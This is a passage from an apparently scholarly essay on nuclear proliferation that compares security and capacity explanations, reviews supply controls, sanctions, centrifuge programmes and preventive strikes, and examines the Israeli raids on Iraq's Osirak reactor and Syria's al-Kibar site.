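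But a state can sign an agreement without receiving much technology. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann's result is also hard to reconcile with Petrovics's finding that cooperation agreements are associated with roll-back, although she looked only at states that already had a programme. Both findings could hold if an agreement gives an undecided government skills that make a weapons programme more tempting, and gives the supplier some influence over a government that has already begun one.

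Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with civil nuclear technology. They found that weapons programmes were linked to help with the fuel cycle, the chain of work from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel. One would expect this link, since the cycle includes enrichment and reprocessing. But a government already considering a bomb will also ask for this kind of help more often, so a correlation cannot easily show whether the help contributed to the weapons programme or the government sought it because it was already considering a bomb.

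### When suppliers can agree to refuse

Denying a state technology works only if every capable seller takes part. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Eliza Gheorghe (2019) divides the participants in the nuclear technology trade into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers, which try to limit what suppliers sell and to attach safeguards to what they do sell. She assumes that the buyer wants a bomb, or the ability to make one at short notice, and asks what determines whether it can get the technology.

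A buyer gains from competition because each seller fears losing the contract to a rival with a lower price or looser conditions. Gheorghe illustrates this with the formula for the number of ways to choose r suppliers from n:

C(n, r) = n! / (r! (n − r)!)

A buyer that invites four of ten possible suppliers to compete for a contract can choose from 210 different groups of four. No government would hold anywhere near that many contests, but a buyer's options do grow quickly as sellers enter the market.

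Great powers can restrict the market if they co-operate. Gheorghe expects this to be easiest when one power dominates and hardest when there are several. When there are two, she expects it to depend on how bitter their rivalry is. On her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, or about one every four years, when the United States and the Soviet Union could rarely work together. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, or one every eight years, after relations had improved. Between 1991 and 2014, when the United States had no equal, only one state acquired them in 24 years, and South Africa disarmed.

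The pattern fits her theory, but it covers only three periods, and much else changed between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and by then several of the states with the strongest industry and motives already had the bomb. Individual cases are better evidence. In the 1970s suppliers proposed to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, in every case the United States blocked the export at least partly or tightened the safeguards on it.

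The main exporters then made some of this restraint permanent. They founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s to agree on common rules. In 1992 the group made exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, a condition the United States had adopted in 1978. Gheorghe thinks such co-operation will get harder as power spreads among more countries. That would also be a problem for chip controls on China.

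Blocking a sale doesn't necessarily stop the programme. Pakistan turned to uranium enrichment and got its bomb, helped by what A.Q. Khan had learned working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that supply controls have mattered by frustrating and delaying programmes they did not end. A government that loses its supplier has to find another seller, pay a smuggler or develop the technology itself, and each of these takes time. Judged by the delay they cause, the controls look more useful than they do in a simple count of new nuclear states. Their value therefore depends on how long the alternative takes.

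### Building the machine at home

R. Scott Kemp raised the strongest objection to the view that capacity limits weapons programmes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied 21 programmes to develop the gas centrifuge, the machine used for most modern uranium enrichment, and concluded that states can build centrifuges without restricted imports.

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins very fast in a vacuum. Uranium enters as a gas, the heavier U-238 moves towards the wall, and the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in U-235. The first useful machines were fairly simple. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, reproduced the design at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. Export controls cover the special steels, carbon fibre and precision parts that make modern centrifuges faster.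 A state that accepts slower machines may be able to do without those parts and build more machines instead.

One can work out how many more. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and the work needed is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium fed in, produced and discarded, and f, p and w are the fractions of U-235 in each. Suppose a state starts with natural uranium, at 0.71 per cent U-235, and wants 25 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent, a common rough figure for one bomb. If it leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste, it needs about 4,800 units. A simple centrifuge that performs one unit a year would take 4,800 years, and a plant with 1,000 of them would take nearly five years.

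A state that has built one working centrifuge still has to make about a thousand that run reliably together, and the capacity side can fairly argue that skill and organisation matter most at this stage. Kemp's evidence also comes only from countries that attempted the machine, and some of the early ones, such as the United States and West Germany, were leading industrial powers. Governments that thought it was beyond them would not appear among the 21. But making a thousand identical machines is an ordinary job for a competent manufacturing industry, and more countries have such an industry now than in 1960. Kemp's argument therefore weakens the case for denial as a permanent policy against a moderately industrial state more than it weakens the idea that capacity matters, because a state still needs engineers and workshops to build centrifuges at home.

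Centrifuge programmes are also hard to detect. Miller reports Kemp's finding that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. An enrichment plant needs no reactor and gives off few signals that outsiders can detect. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. It thought an Iraqi weapon by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, but Iraq had taken up enrichment instead.

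Daniel Salisbury, who studies illicit trade in weapons technology, has written about the unintended effects of supply controls. A shift towards home production or smuggling would be among the most serious. A buyer that learns to make a part no longer depends on the supplier who refused to sell it. Controls that slow one programme can also help to create a supplier for others. A. Q. Khan later used Pakistan's purchasing network to sell nuclear technology to other states.

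### Why civil nuclear power rarely leads to weapons

Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes do not build weapons much more often than other countries, even though such a programme trains engineers, produces plutonium in its reactors and gives a government an excuse to buy enrichment equipment. This suggests that technical capacity is not all that matters.

The table shows his main comparisons. A country counts as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction.

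| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

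The first row seems to give only weak support to the conventional view that energy programmes are dangerous. Its percentages represent only about four starts among countries with an energy programme and 11 among the rest. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were only 1.4 times as high for countries with an energy programme, which was not a statistically significant difference. Countries with reactors already operating were slightly less likely to start than those without, but that comparison rests on a single start.

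The second row is just as fragile. Miller treats North Korea as having had no energy programme, because its reactors were secret and apparently weren't connected to power lines. If North Korea is counted as having had one, the success rates become five of ten with an energy programme and two of seven without. With so few cases, the figures cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they make a very large one unlikely.

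Miller explains the weak link by arguing that civil programmes bring political restraints along with technical skill. One restraint is scrutiny, because reactors are large, foreign firms supply much of the equipment, and inspectors usually come with it. The intelligence figures, from 60 declassified assessments, fit this explanation, although overestimating programmes half the time also shows that agencies did not understand them very well. Governments also choose which assessments to declassify, and may be slower to release embarrassing ones.

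The other restraint is dependence on foreign fuel, because a country that relies on it has something to lose if it is caught building a bomb. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Sweden set up its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon. Its reactors then needed heavy water from the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that it would be cheaper to switch to light water reactors and enriched fuel. That fuel also came from the United States and brought American inspections.

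Taiwan was in a similar position in 1977. Most of the officials at a meeting on American demands said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada also pressed South Korea, threatening to withhold reactors unless Seoul dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant.

Miller concedes that these are easy cases, since all three countries were friendly to the United States and had other reasons to listen to it. India and Pakistan both had energy programmes and built bombs anyway. The United States imposed sanctions on them in the late 1970s, then waived the sanctions when it had more pressing concerns. South Africa's leaders believed they would remain under sanctions because of apartheid whether or not they stopped their weapons programme.

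For the capacity account, these cases mean that it matters who controls the plant and fuel. A state that builds its own plant gains capacity that nobody can take away, whereas a state that buys a reactor and its fuel gains capacity that the seller can threaten to cut off.

### Programmes that fail despite their resources

Hymans gives a different reason for doubting that equipment is the main obstacle. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects, leaving out tentative explorations. Unlike Miller's list, his includes the earliest nuclear powers. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three had taken about 17 years.

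If technology were the main difficulty, one would expect the opposite, because most of the science had become public and the equipment had become available on a black market. Income does not explain the pattern either. Average income per person at the start of a project, in 1990 prices, was lower in the states that succeeded ($3,773) than in those that failed ($5,520).

Hymans attributes the change to management. Most of the early projects took place in countries where officials and scientists could make technical decisions without much interference. Many later ones took place under what he calls neopatrimonial rule, in which a dominant leader can intervene wherever he likes. Such leaders set impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones and turn scientists against each other. They are likely to interfere more the more they want the bomb.

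Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars on its nuclear weapons project over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. When the Americans began bombing in 1991, the regime made its leading nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields. China did much better with fewer advantages. Nie Rongzhen, a general who protected his experts from politics, ran its project, which tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target. Hymans argues that if the project had only kept to schedule, the Cultural Revolution would have disrupted it, as it did China's nuclear submarine project.

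He thinks that badly run programmes also make poor use of foreign help. In 1948 President Juan Perón of Argentina put Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, in charge of a secret fusion project. Perón announced a breakthrough that turned out to be false, and by then he had lost the support of Argentina's own physicists. Foreign training can even cause a programme to lose people. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists, engineers and other specialists left for the West, including several whom President Tito had wanted for his bomb programme.

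Hymans's argument risks being circular, as the security account does when it relies on "reliable" allies. It is easy to find bad management in a project that failed, and to call China an exception because it succeeded. North Korea is also hard to explain, since few states have had a more dominant leader and it still got the bomb. Hymans can answer that he claims only that such states usually take longer and fail more often.

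Hymans's argument supports the capacity account if capacity includes the ability to run a large technical project. It offers much less support for export controls, because outsiders didn't create the bad management. Hymans gives the controls little credit because inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s, whereas the slowdown began in the 1970s. He is right about the formal system, but he leaves out the sales that Washington blocked or restricted in the 1970s by pressuring individual governments. Bad management and restrictions on sales probably both contributed to the slowdown, and the record is too short to show how much each mattered.

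### What delay is worth

Supporters of denial can accept much of what Kemp and Hymans say. Even if a determined state can eventually build its own centrifuges, controls still help if building them takes a long time. Miller makes this point about sanctions. They have seldom forced a state to end its weapons programme, but they may slow it down, which leaves time for the leader to change, the security situation to improve or other governments to offer a deal.

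A simple calculation gives a sense of the possible gain. Suppose that in each year there is a chance h that a programme ends for some such reason. The chance that it ends within d years is then

1 − (1 − h)^d

If a programme has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, one that needs seven years to produce a bomb has about a 30 per cent chance of ending before it does, and one that needs 17 years has about a 58 per cent chance. The 5 per cent is invented, but seven and 17 years are Hymans's averages for projects begun before and after 1970, respectively.

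The result depends on leaders being willing to reconsider the programme. In a country whose leaders face a constant threat and are firmly in power, h may be close to zero, in which case the extra ten years would only postpone the bomb. A new war during the delay can also make leaders more determined to build it. The value of delay therefore depends partly on the motives that the security account describes.

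A poorly managed project may also benefit less from an extra year than a well-managed one, so denial and mismanagement can reinforce each other. Hymans describes Iraq's programme as "abjectly dependent" on unreliable foreign suppliers. A state that dependent is vulnerable to an export ban, unlike Kemp's self-sufficient centrifuge builder.

### Sanctions that work before a programme starts

Sanctions target the decision to build a weapon as well as the means. Earlier work had found them rather ineffective, and Petrovics found no clear link between nuclear sanctions and either the growth or roll-back of programmes. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) offers an explanation: since the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. He found support for this in data on countries worldwide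 from 1950 to 2000, a set of American sanctions episodes, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

The reason is a selection effect. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, so governments could weigh it before they began. If ten states wanted a bomb and eight of them depended heavily on American trade or protection, the threat could be enough to keep those eight from starting. The other two, which depended very little on the United States, would start anyway and continue under sanctions. Anyone who looked only at the sanctions imposed would count two failures out of two, although the policy had stopped eight states out of ten.

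South Korea and Taiwan fit this logic even though they started weapons programmes, because they did so before the threat was credible. Both relied on the United States for protection, trade and nuclear fuel, and they stopped once Washington made clear what they stood to lose.

Deterrence of this kind is hard to prove, because a state that decides against a weapons programme leaves no programme to count, and because the number of new programmes fell while suppliers were tightening their rules and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was gaining members. Still, Miller's argument explains why the states under sanctions since the late 1970s have nearly all been closed, inward-looking regimes, which would otherwise be puzzling. Those regimes had the least to lose from sanctions when they started their programmes, and further sanctions are unlikely to change their minds.

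## What each account predicts for strikes, killings and chip bans

Scholars have proposed more causes of nuclear proliferation than there are states that have built the bomb. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) used three methods to retest 31 variables that earlier statistical studies had treated as significant. Extreme bounds analysis estimates a variable's effect repeatedly, with different combinations of other variables, to see whether the effect persists. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. A random forest combines many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and can detect effects that appear only when several conditions hold together.

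Few variables strongly explained which states had sought or acquired nuclear weapons, and even fewer improved predictions. Etel Solingen's theory of ruling coalitions competes with both the security and the capacity accounts. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, a reply to Bell, Solingen and Malnight (2023) agree that the statistical studies predict little more than a very simple model would. They also point out that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect, because the variable may be a poor measure of what matters. Bell suggests that this is why measures of threat do badly, since a threat affects a nuclear decision only through how leaders perceive it.

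Measures of capacity have a similar weakness. Jo and Gartzke's index of seven assets rated Trinidad and Tobago as more capable of building a nuclear weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traces this to the index counting the manufacture of cars, radios and televisions as evidence that a country had specialists in explosives and electronics. The index did not require the country to have enriched uranium or plutonium.

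In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models on data from different periods and tested each model on other periods. He found that the causes of proliferation had changed since 1945, so a pattern that fits the early nuclear powers may not fit Iran.

Comparing countries is therefore unlikely to settle whether threat or capacity matters more. Following one programme before and after outsiders interfere with it is a better test, because the country's size, history and industry stay much the same and the two accounts predict different reactions.

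### When extra effort cancels the damage

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. The time a state still needs to get a weapon is

T = W / s

where W is the remaining work and s is the speed at which the programme gets through it. It is convenient to measure work in years at the present speed, so that s starts at 1. Speed depends on effort (e), meaning the money, people and priority that leaders give the programme, and on capacity (k), meaning the equipment, materials and skill it can use. Suppose that the two multiply:

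s = e × k

Both are worth including because, as Sagan complains, political scientists have often ignored the technical steps to a bomb, while technical studies have ignored how urgently leaders want one and whether their officials can carry out the plan.

A ban that cuts capacity by a share c reduces speed by the same share. Leaders can cancel its effect by increasing effort by

c / (1 − c)

Offsetting a 30 per cent cut therefore takes 43 per cent more effort. If six years of work remained, the ban would stretch the programme to about 8.6 years with effort unchanged. With 43 per cent more effort it would still take six years, and with 60 per cent more it would take 5.4, which is the risk described in the security account. Larger cuts are much harder to offset, with a 50 per cent cut requiring twice the original effort and an 80 per cent cut five times as much.

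A strike works differently because it destroys things the programme has already made or built. If replacing them takes L years of work, the total left is W + L, and leaders can cancel the delay by increasing effort by

L / W

A late strike is harder to offset than an early one that does the same damage, because there is less work left to speed up. If a strike adds two years of work to a programme with six years remaining, a third more effort would make up for it, but with two years remaining the leaders would have to double their effort. A ban, by contrast, causes more delay the earlier it comes. The 30 per cent cut adds 2.6 years to a six-year programme but only about five months to one with a year left.

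A dormant programme is making no progress, so it has no finishing date to delay. If it would otherwise have stayed dormant, a strike can only hasten it, by persuading the leaders to resume work. If they were going to restart anyway, losing the equipment would still delay them.

Operations researchers have built much more detailed models of this kind. In the one by Brown, Wood and colleagues (2009), an "interdictor" with limited resources chooses which parts of a nuclear project to disrupt. The "proliferator" sees the disruption and rearranges the remaining work to finish a first small batch of weapons as soon as possible. The interdictor looks for the disruption that causes the longest delay after the proliferator has made the best of it:

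max over disruptions (min over plans T)

In the model, the proliferator responds cleverly to disruption, but it wants the weapon as quickly as possible from the start, so disruption can never make the weapon arrive sooner. The model suits a state that is already doing all it can, whereas the security account's warning is about states that could do more.

### When only the scarcer input counts

Multiplying effort by capacity implies that enough money can make up for almost any shortage. That is often unrealistic, since hiring more physicists does little for a laboratory that is waiting for centrifuges. If a programme needs effort and capacity in fixed proportions, its speed is

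s = min(e, k)

where e and k are now the speeds that effort and capacity would each allow on their own.

If a programme has enough effort for a speed of 1.5 but only enough capacity for a speed of 1, it runs at 1. With six years of work left at that speed, a 30 per cent cut in capacity slows the programme to 0.7 and stretches the work to 8.6 years, however much the leaders spend. If effort instead allows a speed of 1 and capacity allows 1.5, the same cut leaves enough capacity for 1.05, which is still more than the programme uses, so the ban causes no delay.

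A strike that adds two years of work delays the programme short of capacity by two years, and more effort does not help. If the programme is short of effort and leaders respond to the strike by doubling effort, speed rises only to 1.5, because capacity then becomes the limit. The eight years of work then take 5.3 years, and the weapon arrives eight months earlier than without the strike.

On these assumptions, both accounts can be right about different programmes. The capacity account fits a state whose leaders are committed to the programme but have poor equipment, while the security account fits one with good equipment and half-hearted leaders. A programme can also move from one situation to the other as it develops.

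Neither version of the model accounts for leaders putting their extra effort into building capacity, as Pakistan's did when they took up enrichment. The break-even formulas are therefore more useful over a few years than over decades.

### Predictions that could fail

The table sets out what each account predicts in its simplest form.

| Measure | Security account predicts | Evidence against it | Capacity account predicts | Evidence against it |
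|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on weapons facilities | Leaders increase effort, so the delay is shorter than the damage implies and the weapon may even come sooner | Effort stays level or falls although the attacker remains a threat | The delay lasts about as long as it takes to replace what the strike destroyed | The weapon arrives on time or early although the strike destroyed something scarce |
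| Killing of leaders | Successors want the weapon at least as much, because the threat has grown | Successors slow or end the programme although the threat remains | The pace changes little, because plants, materials and staff survive | The pace changes sharply although plants, materials and staff are intact |
| Chip ban | The state spends more and finds other ways to do the work, so any delay is short | The delay is long although the state has greatly increased its effort | Work that needs the chips slows down until the state can buy or make enough of them | That work continues at the same pace although the state has far fewer usable chips |

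These tests require a measure of effort that is independent of the result. Otherwise, a defender of the security account could take every quick recovery as proof of greater effort. A defender of the capacity account could similarly conclude after a failed ban that the banned item can't have been scarce. Budgets, hiring and new construction are better evidence of effort, although governments hide much of this.

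A delay after a strike is consistent with both the capacity account and the security account, because rebuilding takes time under either. The security account predicts only that leaders will try harder to make up for the delay. Telling the two accounts apart therefore requires comparing the length of the delay with the damage.

### Why the three measures are unequal tests

Killing a leader mainly changes the threat a state perceives and who responds to it, while leaving the factories, materials and most of the staff in place. It is therefore a useful test of the security account against Hymans's theory about leaders' psychology and Solingen's about ruling coalitions, but a poor test of whether capacity limits the programme. Increased effort after a killing would not settle which of these three accounts is right, because the new leader may have wanted the weapon more than the old one. Killing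 scientists is more like a strike, because it removes skill as well as increasing the threat.

A chip ban mainly changes the target's capacity. The target may see it as hostile, but a ban kills nobody and destroys nothing, so it probably feels less threatening than bombing. If the ban fails to slow a weapon, that may be because the weapon needed few advanced chips, as many guided drones do. Such a failure would be little evidence of what happens when a state loses something essential.

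A strike changes capacity and threat at once, and the finishing date shows only their combined effect. In the multiplying version of the model, if leaders increase effort by a share r after a strike, the time to a weapon becomes

T = (W + L) / (1 + r)

Suppose a programme is six years from finishing a weapon when it is struck, and it finishes seven years after the strike. It may have lost two years of work and increased its effort by 14 per cent, or lost four years of work and increased its effort by 43 per cent. The weapon arrives a year late in both cases, but the leaders reacted about three times as strongly in the second.

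Judging a strike requires an independent estimate of the damage. Without one, the average effect of bombing is hard to interpret, which may be why Petrovics found force linked both to the growth of weapons programmes and to their roll-back.

### Which programmes outsiders choose

Governments choose targets for reasons that may also affect how the target's programme turns out. This selection problem can make a measure look more or less effective than it was.

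*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that invests in nuclear weapons and a rival that sees its progress only imperfectly. If the two have no agreement, the rival waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. The historical evidence broadly fits, according to a summary of the work in Chicago Policy Review, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. In peacetime, preventive attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of cases where estimates put a weapon less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of cases where they put it further off. The data contain only 219 cases, so these percentages represent at most 13 attacks. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was under four years.

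Simply comparing bombed and unbombed programmes would therefore be misleading. Suppose governments bomb programmes that are two years from a weapon and leave alone those that are eight years away, and each strike delays a programme by two years. The bombed states get their weapons after four years and the others after eight. Bombing would appear to speed up programmes by four years, although it delayed every programme it hit.

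Mistaken attacks distort the comparison in the other direction. If a government bombs a country that was not building a weapon, the attack looks like a complete success because no weapon follows. Many of the targets in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were programmes that their governments called peaceful and that international inspectors were monitoring. Some may still have been cover for a weapon, but others might never have produced one.

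*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that the states most vulnerable to American sanctions never start a programme, so sanctions are imposed only on the least vulnerable. Fearon (2002) makes a more general argument about deterrent threats. A state that starts a crisis despite a credible threat is likely to be unusually determined, so further threats made after the crisis begins tend to fail in the cases where they are relatively most credible.

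Nooruddin (2002) found statistical evidence of a related pattern in economic sanctions. He modelled the decision to impose sanctions together with their success, and found that the unmeasured factors that made governments more likely to impose sanctions also made the sanctions less likely to succeed.

The point about deterrence applies only partly to chip bans, because a ban can work by withholding something useful even if it deters nobody. The United States aimed its controls mainly at China, which has a large electronics industry and is better placed than most states to replace what it cannot buy. A ban that failed against China might therefore still hold back a state with less industry, while success there would be strong evidence for the capacity account.

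Researchers can reduce the selection problem by comparing cases that were alike beforehand. In a study described in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu matched members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with similar non-members, partly on each country's estimated likelihood of joining. Members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. Matching cannot correct for intentions that a government conceals, although CSIS notes that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The method would not work well for attacks on nuclear programmes, because they are rare and Iran has no close match that was not bombed.

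### Programmes that nobody sees

All these comparisons also depend on knowing which states had a programme and when. Governments keep such work secret, and CSIS warns that reclassifying a few events can change a study's findings. Outsiders are more likely to bomb or sanction a programme they have found, and programmes with large buildings and foreign suppliers are the easiest to find. A small centrifuge project that succeeds in secret is therefore never recorded as one that somebody tried to stop.

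Interference can drive a state to hide its programme. In 1983, two years after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the CIA failed to identify Iraq's weapons programme. Anyone who judged the strike on that intelligence would have concluded that it had ended the programme. Analysts could also make the opposite error if a strike prompts closer surveillance and they mistake old work they discover for new work.

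Outsiders' beliefs about a programme also affect how they respond to it. Bas and Coe conclude that policies meant to delay programmes or monitor them better may encourage proliferation. On monitoring, Chicago Policy Review explains that a government may become complacent when it learns how little progress a rival has made, giving the rival an opportunity to succeed. A ban could backfire in a similar way, because its effect depends partly on which other measures it replaces. If it slows a programme by two years but persuades a neighbour to call off an attack that would have set the programme back by five, the state gets its weapon three years sooner than it would have without the ban.

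## What limited strikes have done to weapons programmes

A limited strike is an attack meant to destroy particular weapons facilities, not to conquer the state that owns them. Governments have often considered striking a rival's nuclear programme but have seldom done it. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) analysed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Only two came in peacetime, when Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian site in 2007. The others took place during wars already under way, such as the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991.

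With so few cases, judging whether an attack caused a delay depends more on reading each history closely than on statistics. Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less because they often missed, or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explain what helped Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria succeed. Each country had concentrated its work in one place, and Israel knew where it was. In 1991, by contrast, the United States and its allies did not know which Iraqi facilities existed. Iraq and Syria also relied on foreign suppliers, which a raid could frighten off, as when France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid. But Iran had many sites, probably including some secret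 ones, and enough skilled people to rebuild without much outside help.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the attacks which caused delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. As noted earlier, an early strike leaves leaders more time to recover than a late one, but they may lack the means, because a young programme usually has a single plant, built by a foreign company, and few people who could build another.

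### What the Osirak reactor could have done

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Many American and Israeli officials have since credited the raid with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons before the Gulf War. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), tested this belief against Iraqi scientists' memoirs and interviews, and concluded that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

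Iraq wanted a bomb. It had asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France sold it a less suitable type. Estimates of how much plutonium this reactor could have produced differed widely. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and the last column of the table shows how long the reactor would have taken to produce that much at each estimated rate.

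| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, in 1983 | about 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, estimating that one bomb's worth of plutonium would most likely take 10 to 30 years. All these figures apply only if nobody noticed. Making that much plutonium would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, while French technicians worked on the site and filed daily reports. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France supplied the fuel. Reiter therefore expects France would have caught Iraq and cut it off. France also planned to switch to fuel enriched to only 7 per cent, which is much less useful for making plutonium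 than the 93 per cent fuel in the original contract.

One weakness in this part of his argument is that the contract obliged Iraq to admit French technicians only until 1989, so one of the main safeguards could have lapsed before the Gulf War. Iraq had also kept international inspectors out for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, saying the building was unsafe. But Iraq would still have needed French fuel.

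Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, gives a further reason to doubt that Osirak was about to supply plutonium for a bomb. Iraq meant to use the reactor to acquire the know-how it would need if it later got a better reactor without inspections. The raid therefore destroyed a training facility, and losing it could still have set Iraq back, but not by as long as it takes to build a reactor for producing plutonium.

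### What Iraq did next

Saddam responded much as the security account predicts. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. He told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent and that the goal was now to build one in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

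The budget figure is doubtful, since Hymans puts Iraq's spending on the bomb at roughly a billion dollars. The raid also cannot explain all of the growth, because Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, and Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980. Jafar's return and the move to secret sites are more clearly reactions to the raid.

Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while the new work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, and to fit walls that would blow out in an explosion but leave the frame standing, so that repairs would be quick.

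By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more and a plan for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar thought the plant would be ready in 1993 or 1994. Iraq would then have had enough material for one bomb, and the plant would have added about 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year, less than half of what a second bomb would need. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and could have made enough for three a year by 1997. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq "stood on the threshold" in 1991, which therefore probably means it was two to four years from a bomb. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress the core, the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, or a device small enough for a missile.

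### Whether the raid still bought time

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best one. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. If Iraq had not needed to spend so much on enrichment, it might have built a secret plutonium reactor. It started designing one in 1985, under the name Project 182, but dropped it in 1988 when other projects needed the money.

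Reiter replies that Tamsett puts Osirak's plutonium output at 25 kilograms a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Project 182 is also weak evidence for Tamsett's argument. Iraq probably began the project only because it had lost Osirak. It planned to use pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from the bombed reactor, and never got beyond theoretical studies.

Reiter's most convincing point is that Iraq had not solved the design of a bomb by 1991, even with the larger staff it hired after the raid. Because a bomb needs a design as well as material, Iraq would not have had a bomb in time for the Gulf War with or without Osirak. The popular claim that Israel's pilots kept the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq is therefore wrong.

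It is harder to say whether the raid delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb in the long run, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before it built one. Kreps and Fuhrmann credit the peacetime raids with some delay, and France's refusal to rebuild the reactor supports their view. Reiter suspects that the raid sped the programme up. Both views may be partly right, since Iraq lost a way of learning about plutonium but then pursued a bomb with much more determination, in a programme hidden from inspectors. That greater effort supports the security account, while Iraq's failure to build a bomb in the next ten years supports the capacity account.

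### Syria did not rebuild

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that it very likely had been. Syria had not told inspectors about it and had apparently built it with North Korean help. The case met all the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps list: one site, a known location and a foreign supplier.

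Syria cleared the ruins and, as far as outsiders know, never started again. A simple version of the security account would predict a harder push for the bomb, as in Iraq, because the raid had shown how serious the threat from Israel still was. But Syria had much less money than Iraq and far fewer nuclear specialists, and it could expect Israel to bomb any replacement. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made a new reactor nearly impossible, but the government had made no visible attempt to build one in the four years before that.

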